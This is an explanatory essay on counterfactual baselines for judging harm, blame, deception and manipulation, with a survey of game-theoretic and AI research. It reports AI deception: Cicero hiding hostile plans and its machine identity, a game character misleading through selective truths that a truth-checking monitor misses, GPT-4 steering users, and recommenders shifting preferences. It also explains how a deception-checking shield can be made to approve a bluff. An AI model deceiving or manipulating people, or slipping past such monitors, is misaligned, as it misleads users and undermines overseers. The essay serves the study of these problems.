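If agents can adapt, the new game may have more than one equilibrium. With the fine of 6 for calling a bad car good, there is one equilibrium in which sellers tell the truth, the buyer buys only good cars, and she gets 2.5. In another, every seller says "bad" about every car. The word then gives her no information, so she buys anyway and gets 1. A seller with a good car gains nothing by switching to "good", since he already makes the sale, and a seller with a bad car would have to pay the fine. The buyer's payoff with the fine could therefore be either 2.5 or 1.

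Hammond and colleagues therefore define the answer to such a question as a set, with one entry for each equilibrium, and describe several ways to use it. We can ask whether something holds in every equilibrium or in at least one. For example, the fine helps the buyer in some equilibria but not in all. We can also report bounds, in this case that the fine is worth between 0 and 1.5 to her. Or we can assign probabilities to the equilibria and take an average, which is 0.75 if the two outcomes are equally likely.

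Averaging over equilibria can conceal a wide range of possible effects, as Hammond and colleagues' case study of British home insurance shows. Insurers were charging existing customers more than new ones, and the regulator proposed to ban this. In the model there are two firms, switching between them costs a customer £38, and 72% of customers are willing to switch. Before the ban, the firms charge new customers £206 and existing ones £244. The gap equals the switching cost, so customers who are willing to switch are no better or worse off if they do. Depending on the equilibrium, 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72% of all customers switch, an average of 36%. After the ban the figure is either 0% or 43.2%, an average of 21.6%. They conclude that the ban reduces switching by 14.4 percentage points, which confirms the regulator's prediction. But this conclusion relies on weighting the equilibria equally.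 Depending on which equilibria are compared, the effect ranges from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 43.2. The model's other main result doesn't depend on the weights. In every equilibrium, the ban leaves the average customer about £29 worse off, contrary to what the regulator expected.

Knowing which equilibrium people were actually playing may help in working out what they would do in a counterfactual. Suppose we ask which side of the road British people would drive on if petrol cost twice as much. If we solve the game from scratch, driving on the right is a possible answer, because it is also an equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues call solving from scratch the "simplicity principle" and mostly use it, although they note that it can throw away information. Under their alternative, the "closest possible world" principle, an agent keeps its actual policy if the set of policies that would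 be rational for it is the same after the change, so British drivers would stay on the left.

This principle is more sensible, but it doesn't help with the fine, which creates an honest equilibrium that did not exist before. We need a further reason to prefer that equilibrium, such as that people tend to use words in their ordinary meaning when they lose nothing by it. That is a plausible claim about human conventions, but it doesn't follow from the game. When firms set prices repeatedly, there can be far more equilibria, so choosing a competitive baseline needs a similar reason.

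### When either lie would have been enough

Suppose a more cautious buyer buys a car only if at least one of two advisers recommends it. Both know the car is bad but recommend it, and she loses 3. Philosophers call her loss overdetermined, because she would still have bought the car if either adviser had kept quiet. Under the but-for test, neither lie therefore caused her loss. With silence as the default action, the formula of Richens and colleagues also assigns each adviser a harm of 0.

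The result is weaker but still holds when each adviser might fail to convince her. Suppose each recommendation has an independent 80% chance of convincing her, and one is enough. The chance that at least one works is 0.96, and the chance that only the first adviser's works is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Given that she bought the car, the probability that she would not have done so without the first adviser is 0.16/0.96 = 1/6. The total harm to her is 3, so each adviser is responsible for an expected harm of 3 × 1/6 = 0.5. Their shares add up to 1, which leaves 2 of the 3 attributed to neither adviser.

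Definitions that involve intention can have the same gap. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed, but not otherwise. In one of the paper's examples, a spy sends a submarine a signal that never arrives, and the submarine happens to sail into the minefield anyway. The spy did not intentionally cause this, because it would have happened regardless. An adviser who is certain that the other will lie seems to be in a similar position, since the sale would go through even if she stayed silent. This is awkward, because a liar could then avoid meeting the definition by finding someone else who will also lie.

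Beckers and colleagues' method of holding some facts as they actually were works when one cause takes effect before another can, as Batman's heart attack did. But when both lies persuade the buyer at once, the second adviser's lie is one of the actual facts, so if we remove the first lie and hold the second fixed, she still buys the car. Neither lie is a cause on its own, but the two together are, because removing both changes the outcome and removing only one does not. Under a looser test that lets us imagine the other adviser silent, each lie is a cause by itself. Neither test determines how much of the loss each adviser should bear.

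**Changing the whole group's behaviour.** Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, discuss 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least 10 of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, so each does the same, and the fish die. An earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measures a person's blame by how much more likely the act made the outcome than an alternative would have, multiplied by

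(N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

where N sets how much the cost matters. By this definition each fisherman has almost no blame, although the group is clearly to blame.

Friedenberg and Halpern apply the same formula to groups. They compare what happened with what the group could have brought about by coordinating, for example by installing sensors or lobbying for limits on catches, and they take into account the effort and expense of coordinating. The group is very blameworthy if the fishermen could have coordinated easily, but not if no two of them speak the same language. This baseline does not predict what the fishermen would have done, because it ignores whether they would have wanted to coordinate.

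Discounting for the difficulty of coordination makes sense for fishermen but less so for liars. Two advisers who have never met would find it hard to coordinate, but neither needs the other's help to stop lying. A moralised baseline, in which everyone does their duty, avoids this problem because both advisers would have been honest and the buyer would have kept her money. This baseline is harder to apply to the fishermen, because it is unclear what one person's duty is when nine can overfish without doing any damage.

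**Averaging over subsets.** To divide a group's blame among its members, Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing gains or costs. Each member's share is how much the group's blame rises when that member joins, averaged over all the orders in which the members could join one at a time. One adviser changing course alone prevents nothing, but both together prevent a loss of 3, so the whole 3 goes to whoever joins last. Each adviser is last in half of the orders, so each bears 1.5. Friedenberg and Halpern note that this is the only method that shares out all of the blame, doesn't depend on how people are named, and never lowers a person's share when their contribution to every subset rises.

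In one worked example, five of seven committee members vote against a bill that needed four votes to pass. One who voted no believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that members could raise everyone's chances by lobbying. Her share of the blame is 0.073, out of 0.390 for the group. If she had thought the others had only a 40% chance, her share would be 0.125, because lobbying would have mattered more. A member with the original beliefs who voted yes still gets 0.022, since she could have lobbied too. These differences are reasonable, but they make blame depend on what people say they believed, which is hard to check.

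*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) finds faults in the standard ways of averaging. The Shapley value does not ensure that agents have an incentive to perform better. The Banzhaf index, which gives every subset equal weight, can assign too much blame. Suppose three advisers all lie to a buyer, who needs two recommendations to buy and loses 3 when she does. One adviser's switch to honesty changes the outcome for two of the four possible subsets of the others who might also switch, so the Banzhaf index assigns each adviser half the loss, or 1.5. The total blame is 4.5, which is more than she lost. The paper's own method avoids both faults but tends to assign too little blame.

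How the advisers split the loss may not matter to the buyer. Friedenberg and Halpern describe joint and several liability, a legal rule that lets a victim recover the full amount from any one of the wrongdoers, who can then pursue the others for their shares. This seems the right way to combine the remedies. Changing the whole group's behaviour in the counterfactual determines what the buyer lost, and averaging over subsets determines what the advisers owe each other.

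### Measuring influence on other agents

Researchers who train several AI agents together have also needed to measure how much one agent affects another. Natasha Jaques and colleagues proposed an early measure in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They rewarded each agent for influencing what the others did. If an agent takes action a, its influence on another agent's choice b is

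Σ P(b | a) × log [ P(b | a) / P̄(b) ]

where the sum runs over the other agent's possible choices. P̄(b) is the probability of b averaged over all the actions the first agent might have taken, each weighted by how likely the first agent was to take it. The other agent's policy stays fixed in this calculation. Agents trained with the reward consistently achieved higher collective returns, and in some experiments they developed ways of communicating. An agent could also estimate its influence from its own model of the others, without access to their rewards.

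However, this is the wrong baseline for measuring wrongdoing, because it compares a speaker's behaviour with his own average behaviour. Suppose the car buyer buys when she hears "good" and declines when she hears "bad". An honest seller says each word half the time, so each statement moves her probability of buying from an average of ½ to either 1 or 0, and his influence is one bit. A seller who always says "good", even when the car is bad, has zero influence by this measure, because his actual behaviour is the same as his average behaviour.

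Other work uses different baselines. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) predicts how another road user would have moved if a self-driving car had not been there. This resembles the baseline in which the seller was never there. It would detect the consistent liar's influence if the buyer would otherwise have bought nothing. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) has each agent maximise control over its own future and treats the other agents as interference. The paper suggests that the same approach could measure influence over others, but leaves this for later work.

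None of these measures shows whether the influence did any harm. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, measure how much of an act's effect on an outcome passes through particular other agents. In their main example, an AI system recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. The patient does badly after treatment C. Would treatment E have been better? Perhaps E is no better for the patient, but recommending it would have led the clinician to step in. To separate these possibilities, the method compares three courses of events:

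1. The AI recommends E, and everyone responds as they naturally would.
2. The AI recommends C, as it actually did.
3. The AI recommends C and sticks to its actual later actions, but the clinician acts as in the first case.

The difference in outcome between the last two is the effect that passes through the clinician. In the used-car case, the seller still says "good" but the buyer declines, as she would have if he had been honest. She saves 3, so the whole effect of the lie passes through her choice. Keeping her action fixed removed that effect.

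Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients whose treatment had failed. They looked for single changes that would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. Even when the clinician trusted the AI fairly strongly, close to 40% of such changes to the AI's actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. Someone who looked only at the total effect would have blamed the AI's choice of treatment for results that depended largely on how the clinician responded.

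These effects can't be computed from records of behaviour alone. Triantafyllou and colleagues also assume noise monotonicity, meaning that each variable's possible values can be ordered so that increasing its hidden random noise never moves it down the order. In a simulation where they knew the right answers, assuming the wrong order could cause large errors.

Noise monotonicity also conflicts with the independence convention of Hammond and colleagues. Under that convention, the probability that the seller who speaks up half the time would have called a bad car "good" was one half. Under noise monotonicity it is 1, because the hidden mood that made him speak about a good car would also have made him speak about a bad one.

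## Deception: compared with honesty or with silence

Whether a lie harmed someone and whether it deceived her are separate questions. Compared with silence, the car seller's lie cost the buyer nothing, but he still seems to have deceived her. A definition of deception therefore needs a baseline of its own. In the definition that Ward and colleagues proposed for causal games in 2023, a signaller deceives a target about a proposition if three conditions hold:

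1. The signaller intends to bring about the target's decision.
2. The target believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. The signaller does not believe it.

Ward and colleagues define beliefs and intentions by behaviour, and each definition contains a counterfactual. People usually think of both as states of mind, which are hard to attribute to software.

### Belief and intention

An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. The modeller tests for this by letting the agent observe the truth and working out what it would then do, so the baseline for belief is an informed version of the same agent. Under this definition, someone who would buy a car whatever she knew about its quality has no belief about its quality.

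This definition makes belief depend on the stakes. The car buyer thinks there is a one-half chance that the car is good, and she pays 5 for it. She would do the same if she knew it was good, so she counts as believing that it is good. At a price of 7 she would decline, so she would count as believing that it is bad. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no notion of belief may measure deception less precisely than a continuous one.

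The test for intention is the one that excused the spy whose signal never arrived: whether another choice would have been just as good for the agent with the outcome guaranteed. Ward and colleagues made this precise in 2024 with a set of reference policies, which are policies the agent could have followed instead. The agent intends an outcome of its actual policy π if, for some reference policy π′,

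expected payoff under π ≤ expected payoff under π′ with the outcome fixed as it was under π

and if no smaller set of outcomes, fixed in fewer circumstances, would also satisfy the inequality. The last requirement excludes side effects. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were sure of getting the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire. Guaranteeing the destruction of the car would not change his mind, so he did not intend it.

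### The war game

In the war game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and can bluff a target by defending when weak. The signaller gets 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the target would attack only if it saw a retreat.

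| Signaller's policy | Average payoff if the target attacks whoever retreats | Average payoff if the target never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Always retreat | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1 |

Suppose the signaller is weak and defends. The target holds off, as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, but it would attack if it knew the signaller was weak. It therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour does not depend on the proposition that it is strong, and by the definition it does not believe that proposition. Bluffing earns the signaller 2.9 and honesty only 2.8, but honesty would earn 3.0 if the target were certain not to attack. The signaller therefore bluffs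 to prevent an attack, so it intends to prevent one, and all three conditions hold.

Suppose the target sees no signal. Nine signallers in ten are strong, so the target gets 0.9 on average by holding off and 0.1 by attacking. It would therefore hold off, just as it does when it sees the bluff. Compared with silence, the bluff doesn't change the target's decision, false belief or payoff. But whenever the signaller is weak, the bluff lowers the target's payoff by 1 compared with honesty, because an honest signaller would have retreated and the target would have attacked.

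The second condition doesn't capture this difference, because it requires only that the target have a false belief, regardless of where the belief came from. Whether the bluff counts as deception therefore depends on the reference policy in the first condition. If the only reference policy is to always retreat, it would earn 2.1 even if the defender were guaranteed not to be attacked. This is less than 2.9, so by this test there is no intention to prevent an attack and therefore no deception. The 2024 definition requires only one suitable reference policy, so the bluff counts as deception whenever the set of reference policies includes the honest one.

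Honesty is a useful baseline here because it shows what the target could have learned from the signal. It is not a moralised baseline, since hardly anyone thinks an army owes its enemy an honest signal.

### Honest mistakes

Ward and colleagues use two cases to check that the definition does not classify honest signallers as deceptive. In the first, one submarine sends another the location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and the receiver forms a false belief. The sender wanted to influence the receiver's course, but not to produce the course it took. Under the 2023 paper's rule, an agent intends only the best possible outcome of whatever it influences, so the definition's first condition, which requires intent, is not met.

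That rule gives wrong results in other cases. For example, an algorithm might show people addictive videos to keep them watching. Its best possible outcome may be that a viewer falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot influence. Under the rule, the algorithm intends the viewer to fall asleep but does not intend the watching that its videos cause. The 2024 definition drops the rule, so the algorithm intends the watching and not the sleep. The definition still excuses the submarine, because guaranteeing a wrong course would not make any other message as good as the honest one.

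In the second case, a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time mistakenly sees it land in, and calls it in. The umpire intentionally gives the player a false belief. But the umpire believes it too, and would have made a different call if he had known the ball was out, so the third condition is not met.

The third condition is met if the signaller lacks the belief, even if it does not believe the opposite. For example, a seller might call every car good without looking, and would say the same even if he looked. He does not believe that the car he is selling is good, so he can deceive a buyer without knowing that it is bad.

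### A deception check during training

Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into a program. Given a policy, a reference policy and a proposition, it tries every combination of the game's chance variables and reports deception if all the definition's conditions hold in at least one. This exhaustive search ensures that it reports deception whenever the definition is met, and only then.

The researchers used this check as a "shield", a monitor that stops an agent from adopting an unsafe policy during training. Training starts from a reference policy known to be safe. The program then calculates the policy with the highest reward and checks it against the current one. If the check finds no deception, the agent adopts the new policy, which also becomes the reference for later checks.

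In the war game, a signaller trained without a shield learned to bluff, while one trained with a shield learned the best honest policy. In a second game, the signaller knows a number that is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability and sends a report to the target, who has to guess the number. The signaller usually benefits when the target guesses correctly, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong guess. This is rare enough that the target should always follow the report. The shielded signaller again learned the best honest policy. Sahbane and colleagues also tried path-specific objectives, which remove the signaller's ability to influence the target during training. This worked in the war game, but in the second game the signaller learned nothing, because influencing the target was its only way to gain.

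Both games last a single step and are easy to solve by hand. Sahbane and colleagues note that trying every combination may be impractical in larger games. They also note that shielding needs a safe policy to start from, and that nobody knows whether it converges on good policies.

The check can also fail because of the starting policy. Suppose training in the war game starts from always retreating. This policy is not deceptive under the definition, because the signaller does not intend to bring on an attack. The program would then calculate that bluffing is the best policy and compare it with always retreating. Given the figures of 2.1 and 2.9, this comparison would show no intention to prevent an attack, so the shield would approve the bluff and make it the new reference policy. A starting policy therefore has to be informative as well as harmless.

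### Withholding information

An earlier definition, by Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, does not mention intention. Roughly, a signaller has an incentive to deceive a target about a fact if, in equilibrium:

- the signaller influences the target's decision,
- it would have no such influence if the target could see the fact, and
- the target acts differently from how it would if it could see the fact.

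The baseline is a target who knows the truth. The paper proves that if the signaller affects the target's payoff only through the target's decision, the target does best when the signaller is truthful. Silence, or anything else short of the whole relevant truth, can therefore count as deception.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI system earns a reward for predicting accurately whether a diamond is in a vault. It can state its prediction in coordinates that no human understands or in plain words, but only the coordinates earn the reward. The system therefore uses the coordinates, and the human overseer learns nothing and has to guess. By the 2022 definition, the system has an incentive to deceive her, although it does not benefit from her ignorance. The 2023 definition gives the opposite result, because plain words would earn the system nothing even if her guess were guaranteed to stay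 the same, so the system does not intend her guess.

In another example, an AI system that always wants to prevent a nuclear launch can pass on or withhold an intelligence report that it has not read. If an incoming attack is more likely than not, the human commander would launch without the report, so the system reveals it. If an attack is less likely, she would not launch, so the system withholds it. Under the 2022 definition, the system then has an incentive to deceive her about something it does not know itself. The paper suggests that a definition based on honesty, meaning accurately reporting one's own beliefs, would exclude this case, but warns that a system could satisfy it by manipulating its own beliefs.

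Withholding the report can still count as deception when the definition requires intention. Suppose the report warns of an attack and the system withholds it to prevent a launch. The commander acts as though no attack is coming, and the system's behaviour does not depend on whether one is coming. All three conditions of the 2023 definition then hold. This seems right, since keeping someone from finding out can be as deliberate as lying to her.

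The same reasoning applies to a car seller who keeps quiet about defects. If buyers still buy, he earns 5 on every car. Disclosure would earn him 2.5 on average, or 5 if the sales were guaranteed, so compared with disclosure he intends the sales. His silence is therefore deception when the car is bad. But if silence is the only reference policy, there is no other policy to compare his behaviour with, so it does not count as deception.

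Philosophers disagree about the role of omissions in deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) cites several who think omissions can play a critical role, and one who counts maintaining a false belief as deception, as well as causing one. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) likewise defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts to "create or maintain" a belief that the model considers false. Maintaining a belief means preventing its loss, so there must be an alternative in which the person would have lost it. That alternative must be disclosure, because silence would leave the belief in place.

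### Signals compared with what the receiver already thought

Biologists describe some fireflies and butterflies as deceptive, though these insects presumably intend nothing. The philosopher Brian Skyrms therefore proposed a definition based on benefit. Fallis and Lewis explain in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that it has two parts. A signal is misleading if it raises the probability of a state of the world that does not hold, or lowers the probability of the one that does. It is deceptive if the sender uses it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

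Skyrms's definition of deception uses two baselines. He decides whether a signal is misleading by comparing the receiver's probabilities after the signal with those before it. To determine who benefits, he compares the payoffs with what the sender and receiver would have got if the receiver had known the truth for certain.

One of his games, in Fallis and Lewis's version, concerns an animal species with three equally common types of female. A female knows her own type and signals to a male, who then chooses where to mate. In the table, the female's payoff comes first.

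| Female's type | On land | In water | On the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal and aquatic females use another. A male who receives the shared signal chooses the beach, which is worth 8 to him, over land or water, each worth 5 on average. If the female is amphibious, she has deceived him under Skyrms's definition. The signal raised the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2. She gets 10 instead of the 2 that an informed male would have given her, and he gets 8 instead of 10.

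But the male in effect learns from the signal that the female is terrestrial or amphibious, which is true, and his probability that she is amphibious rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Fallis and Lewis agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits the sender, but argue that he counts too many signals as misleading. On their account, a person is misled when her probabilities end up further from the truth, and the male's have moved closer to it.

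Both sexes do better with the signals than with silence. With no signal, the male would choose the water, and he would average 6.7 and the female 4. With the signals, he averages 8.7 and she averages 10. With full information, he would average 10 and she 4.7, so the signals leave males worse off than full information would.

Suppose instead that terrestrial and amphibious females state their own type 7/9 of the time and each other's type 2/9 of the time. When an amphibious female says "terrestrial", the male's probability that she is amphibious falls from 1/3 to 2/9, so this signal is misleading. But he still does best on the beach whichever of the two types she states, so the misleading signal doesn't change what he does, and everyone gets the same payoffs as with the shared signal. By Ward and colleagues' test, he does not believe that she is terrestrial, because if he did, he would choose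 land.

In *Deception as cooperation*, Martínez argues that we should evaluate the whole code (the sender's and receiver's strategies together) instead of single signals. He treats the two parties as joint managers of a communication channel and asks how much information it must carry for each to come within a given distance of the best possible payoff. If there are three equally likely states and each calls for a different action, choosing correctly every time takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits per signal. With fewer bits, some errors are unavoidable even when the parties' interests coincide. Martínez finds that individual signals can count as deceptive under Skyrms's definition even when the code respects both parties' interests equally.

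This is a sensible way to evaluate a system of communication, but averaging over all encounters can hide an individual's loss. Without a signal, a male who meets an amphibious female would have chosen the water and got 10. The shared signal leads him to the beach, where he gets 8, so he loses 2 even compared with silence. Averaging over all car sales likewise understates what the lie cost one buyer.

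### Bluffs that everyone expects

Fallis and Lewis think that deception should be possible even in poker, where players know that their opponents bluff. A big bet may not convince an opponent that the player has a strong hand, but it can create enough doubt to make the opponent fold.

Expected bluffs are a problem for a definition that uses the receiver's earlier probabilities as its baseline. In the war game every signaller defends, so a target that knows this learns nothing from seeing a defence, and its probability that the signaller is strong stays at 0.9. A weak signaller's bluff is therefore not misleading by Skyrms's test, and so not deceptive, but it is deceptive by Ward and colleagues' definition. The facts of the game are the same under both definitions, but Skyrms's baseline is what the target thought before the signal, and Ward and colleagues' baseline is an honest signaller.

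The same puzzle arises with predators that copy the mating signals of their prey. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* discusses whether the predator's signal would still be deceptive if the prey adapted to treat it as equally likely to come from a mate or a predator, and so no longer drew a wrong conclusion from it. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis note that such a receiver learns something true, namely that the signal comes from either a mate or a mimic. They still think mimicry is deceptive, and offer a new account of what signals mean to explain how it misleads.

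An honest baseline leads to this verdict without a new account of meaning. If predators did not copy the signal, prey could learn from it that a mate was nearby, and the copying destroys that information even when the prey expect it. Under this baseline, an agent also cannot excuse its bluffs by making them habitual. *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* presents games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent while information still passes between the players.

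The drawback of this baseline is that it counts ordinary poker bluffs as deception. That seems acceptable as long as nobody infers that bluffing in poker is wrong, since the players agree to a game in which they do not owe each other the truth about their cards.

### Applying the definitions to language models

To apply the intention test to a language model, researchers have to find out what the model would have said if the outcome had been certain anyway. Ward and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4 by editing its prompts. In one experiment, they instructed it to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed, but when the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting. By the intention test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

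The test can also go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or may have led GPT-4 to give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than establish that the user already knew how to make C-4, so the second answer is not a clean counterfactual for the first.

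The belief test has a similar weakness. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Telling a model the truth to see how it would behave if informed may therefore also change the role it is playing.

Despite these problems, the intention test captures a distinction that a check for false statements misses. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) contrasts a model that repeats a common misconception because training made those words likely with one that chooses a false statement for its expected misleading effect. Both may produce the same sentence, but if the listener were certain to hold the false belief anyway, only the second model would lose its reason for producing it.

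Other researchers focus on the effects of deception. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of language models playing *Among Us*, treats deception as an action that shifts other players' beliefs and votes. Applying this definition again requires estimating how those players would otherwise have voted.

Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, use Ward and colleagues' definition to decide which research falls under a proposed set of safety rules. They classify Cicero, which Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, as deceptive. Its developers trained it on a truthful subset of game data and aimed for largely honest dialogue. But a filter removed messages that would have revealed hostile plans, so Cicero could talk of cooperation while preparing an attack. It also played 40 games against 82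 people without telling them that it was a machine. Starace and colleagues conclude that Cicero deceived these players about both its plans and its identity. The conclusion about identity is based on an omission, so it requires a baseline in which Cicero tells players that it is a machine.

Starace and colleagues also describe their own deceptive game character, which misleads players simulated by language models. In 95.8% of cases it relied on misdirection, using true statements and selective framing instead of falsehoods. A monitor that checked each statement for truth would have missed nearly all of this deception. Detecting it would require comparing what the players did with what they would have done had they known what the character left out.

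## Manipulation: how a person would have thought or chosen otherwise

A man who doesn't want a friend to board a plane can tell her about recent plane crashes, all of them real. Comparing him with an honest speaker does not help much, because he was one. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give this kind of case as an example of manipulation by telling the truth, and they treat deception as one special case of manipulation. They describe manipulation by AI systems along four axes:

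- *Incentive*: influencing people increases the reward that the system gets in training.
- *Intent*: the system behaves as though it were reasoning or planning about how the influence serves its objective.
- *Covertness*: the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change her.
- *Harm*: the influence leaves her worse off.

Incentives, intent, covertness and harm are all hard to build into a definition of manipulation. A system may have an incentive to manipulate but never learn to act on it, and an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition without it would count a system that did something covert and harmful once while trying random actions. On covertness, Carroll and colleagues argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if they don't. Changing the default on an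 organ donor form can greatly increase registrations through inertia alone. Some people regard that as beneficial manipulation, while others think that bypassing someone's deliberation is itself a harm.

Judging harm also requires a baseline. Suppose a video app shows a viewer either a cookery clip or a political rant on each of two evenings. When she is calm, she has a 50% chance of watching a cookery clip and a 30% chance of watching a rant. If the app shows her a rant on the first evening, she is angry on the second, when her chance of watching a cookery clip falls to 20% and her chance of watching a rant rises to 90%. Two cookery clips get 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 views on average, and two rants get 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. An app that maximises views over both evenings will therefore make her angry. Whether it has manipulated her depends partly on how she would have felt and chosen otherwise.

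### The person's starting point

The simplest baseline is the person's state before the influence. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) describes manipulation as a way to get someone to do what they were "not initially inclined to do", but good advice does this too. Carroll and colleagues criticise earlier work on recommender systems (programs that choose what to show each user) for equating manipulation with any significant change in preferences. People change without being manipulated, often for the better, and a news recommender that keeps its readers informed is supposed to change their beliefs.

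Comparing a person with their starting point can also miss influence that keeps them the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, initially likes to hear. Charlie endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, so the chatbot encourages them, although he would otherwise have come to question them later. If he never does, the comparison shows no influence.

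### Natural drift

A better comparison for Charlie is with how he would have changed if the chatbot had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues (2024) define influence this way. A system influences a person's preferences if it changes how likely those preferences are to develop in various ways over time, compared with an "inaction policy", which always does nothing. Charlie's chatbot influences him by this definition. If the viewer would have stayed calm without the app, the rants influenced her and the cookery did not.

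It is often unclear what "without the app" means. Carroll and colleagues (2023) ask whether the absence of a recommender means random recommendations, a list with the newest items first, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. If the viewer would otherwise have used a rival app full of rants, she would have been angry anyway, so this app made no difference. A dishonest car dealer likewise seems to make no difference if the buyer would otherwise have gone to another dishonest dealer.

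Natural drift may also not be desirable. People left alone might become more polarised, and a system that moderated their views would then count as influencing them. The baseline is reasonable for detecting influence, but a further argument is needed to show that the influence was bad.

### Estimating natural preference shifts

Even if everyone agrees to compare with natural drift, somebody has to estimate it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a method with five steps:

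1. Collect records of the items that past recommenders offered and the items that users chose.
2. Train a neural network to infer each user's current preferences from her history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method assumes a rule that links them to choices: the more a user values an item, the likelier she is to pick it. Training adjusts the network until the inferred preferences predict the recorded choices.
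3. Simulate a new recommender. The network infers a user's preferences, the recommender offers a list, the simulated user picks an item, and the pick joins her history. This repeats for as many rounds as needed.
4. Run the same simulation with a recommender that offers random items. The paper calls the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".
5. Take the items that users pick under the new recommender, and compare their value under the preferences that it produces with their value under the natural preferences. The gap is the penalty.

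Carroll and colleagues would ideally like to know how users' preferences would develop if users could see all content and had full control over their own development. No data exist on such users, so random offers are used as a substitute, which at least keeps the recommender from choosing what users see.

The method penalises departures from the user's initial preferences as well. Let E be the value of the chosen items to the user at the time, E₀ their value under her initial preferences and Eₙ their value under her natural preferences. The training objective is then

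E − ν₁(E − E₀) − ν₂(E − Eₙ)

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the size of the two penalties. If both are one third, the objective is simply the average of E, E₀ and Eₙ.

To apply this to the two evenings of video, we can treat the chance that the viewer watches a clip as the clip's value to her. A random feed would show her a rant on the first evening half the time, so in her natural state she has an even chance of being angry on the second evening.

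| Clips | Judged by her mood at the time | Judged by her initial calm | Judged by her mood under a random feed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery twice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Rants twice | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

The penalties make cookery the better choice only if the random feed is fairly mild. If nine tenths of the app's catalogue is rants, a random feed will probably make her angry too. The averages become 0.91 for cookery and 0.98 for rants, so the penalised app goes back to showing rants. A random recommender is therefore neutral only relative to the catalogue it draws from.

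Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. These users tended to drift towards preferences that were easy to satisfy. They also made users with certain preferences more predictable, which created an incentive for recommenders to push users towards those preferences. The researchers compared recommenders that planned only one step ahead with ones that planned for long-term engagement.

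| Recommender | Value at the time | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender changed users' preferences so much that their earlier selves would have given its items a slightly negative value. The penalty prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%, a larger drop than the "slight" one the paper describes. The rise in the sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised recommenders were maximising that sum.

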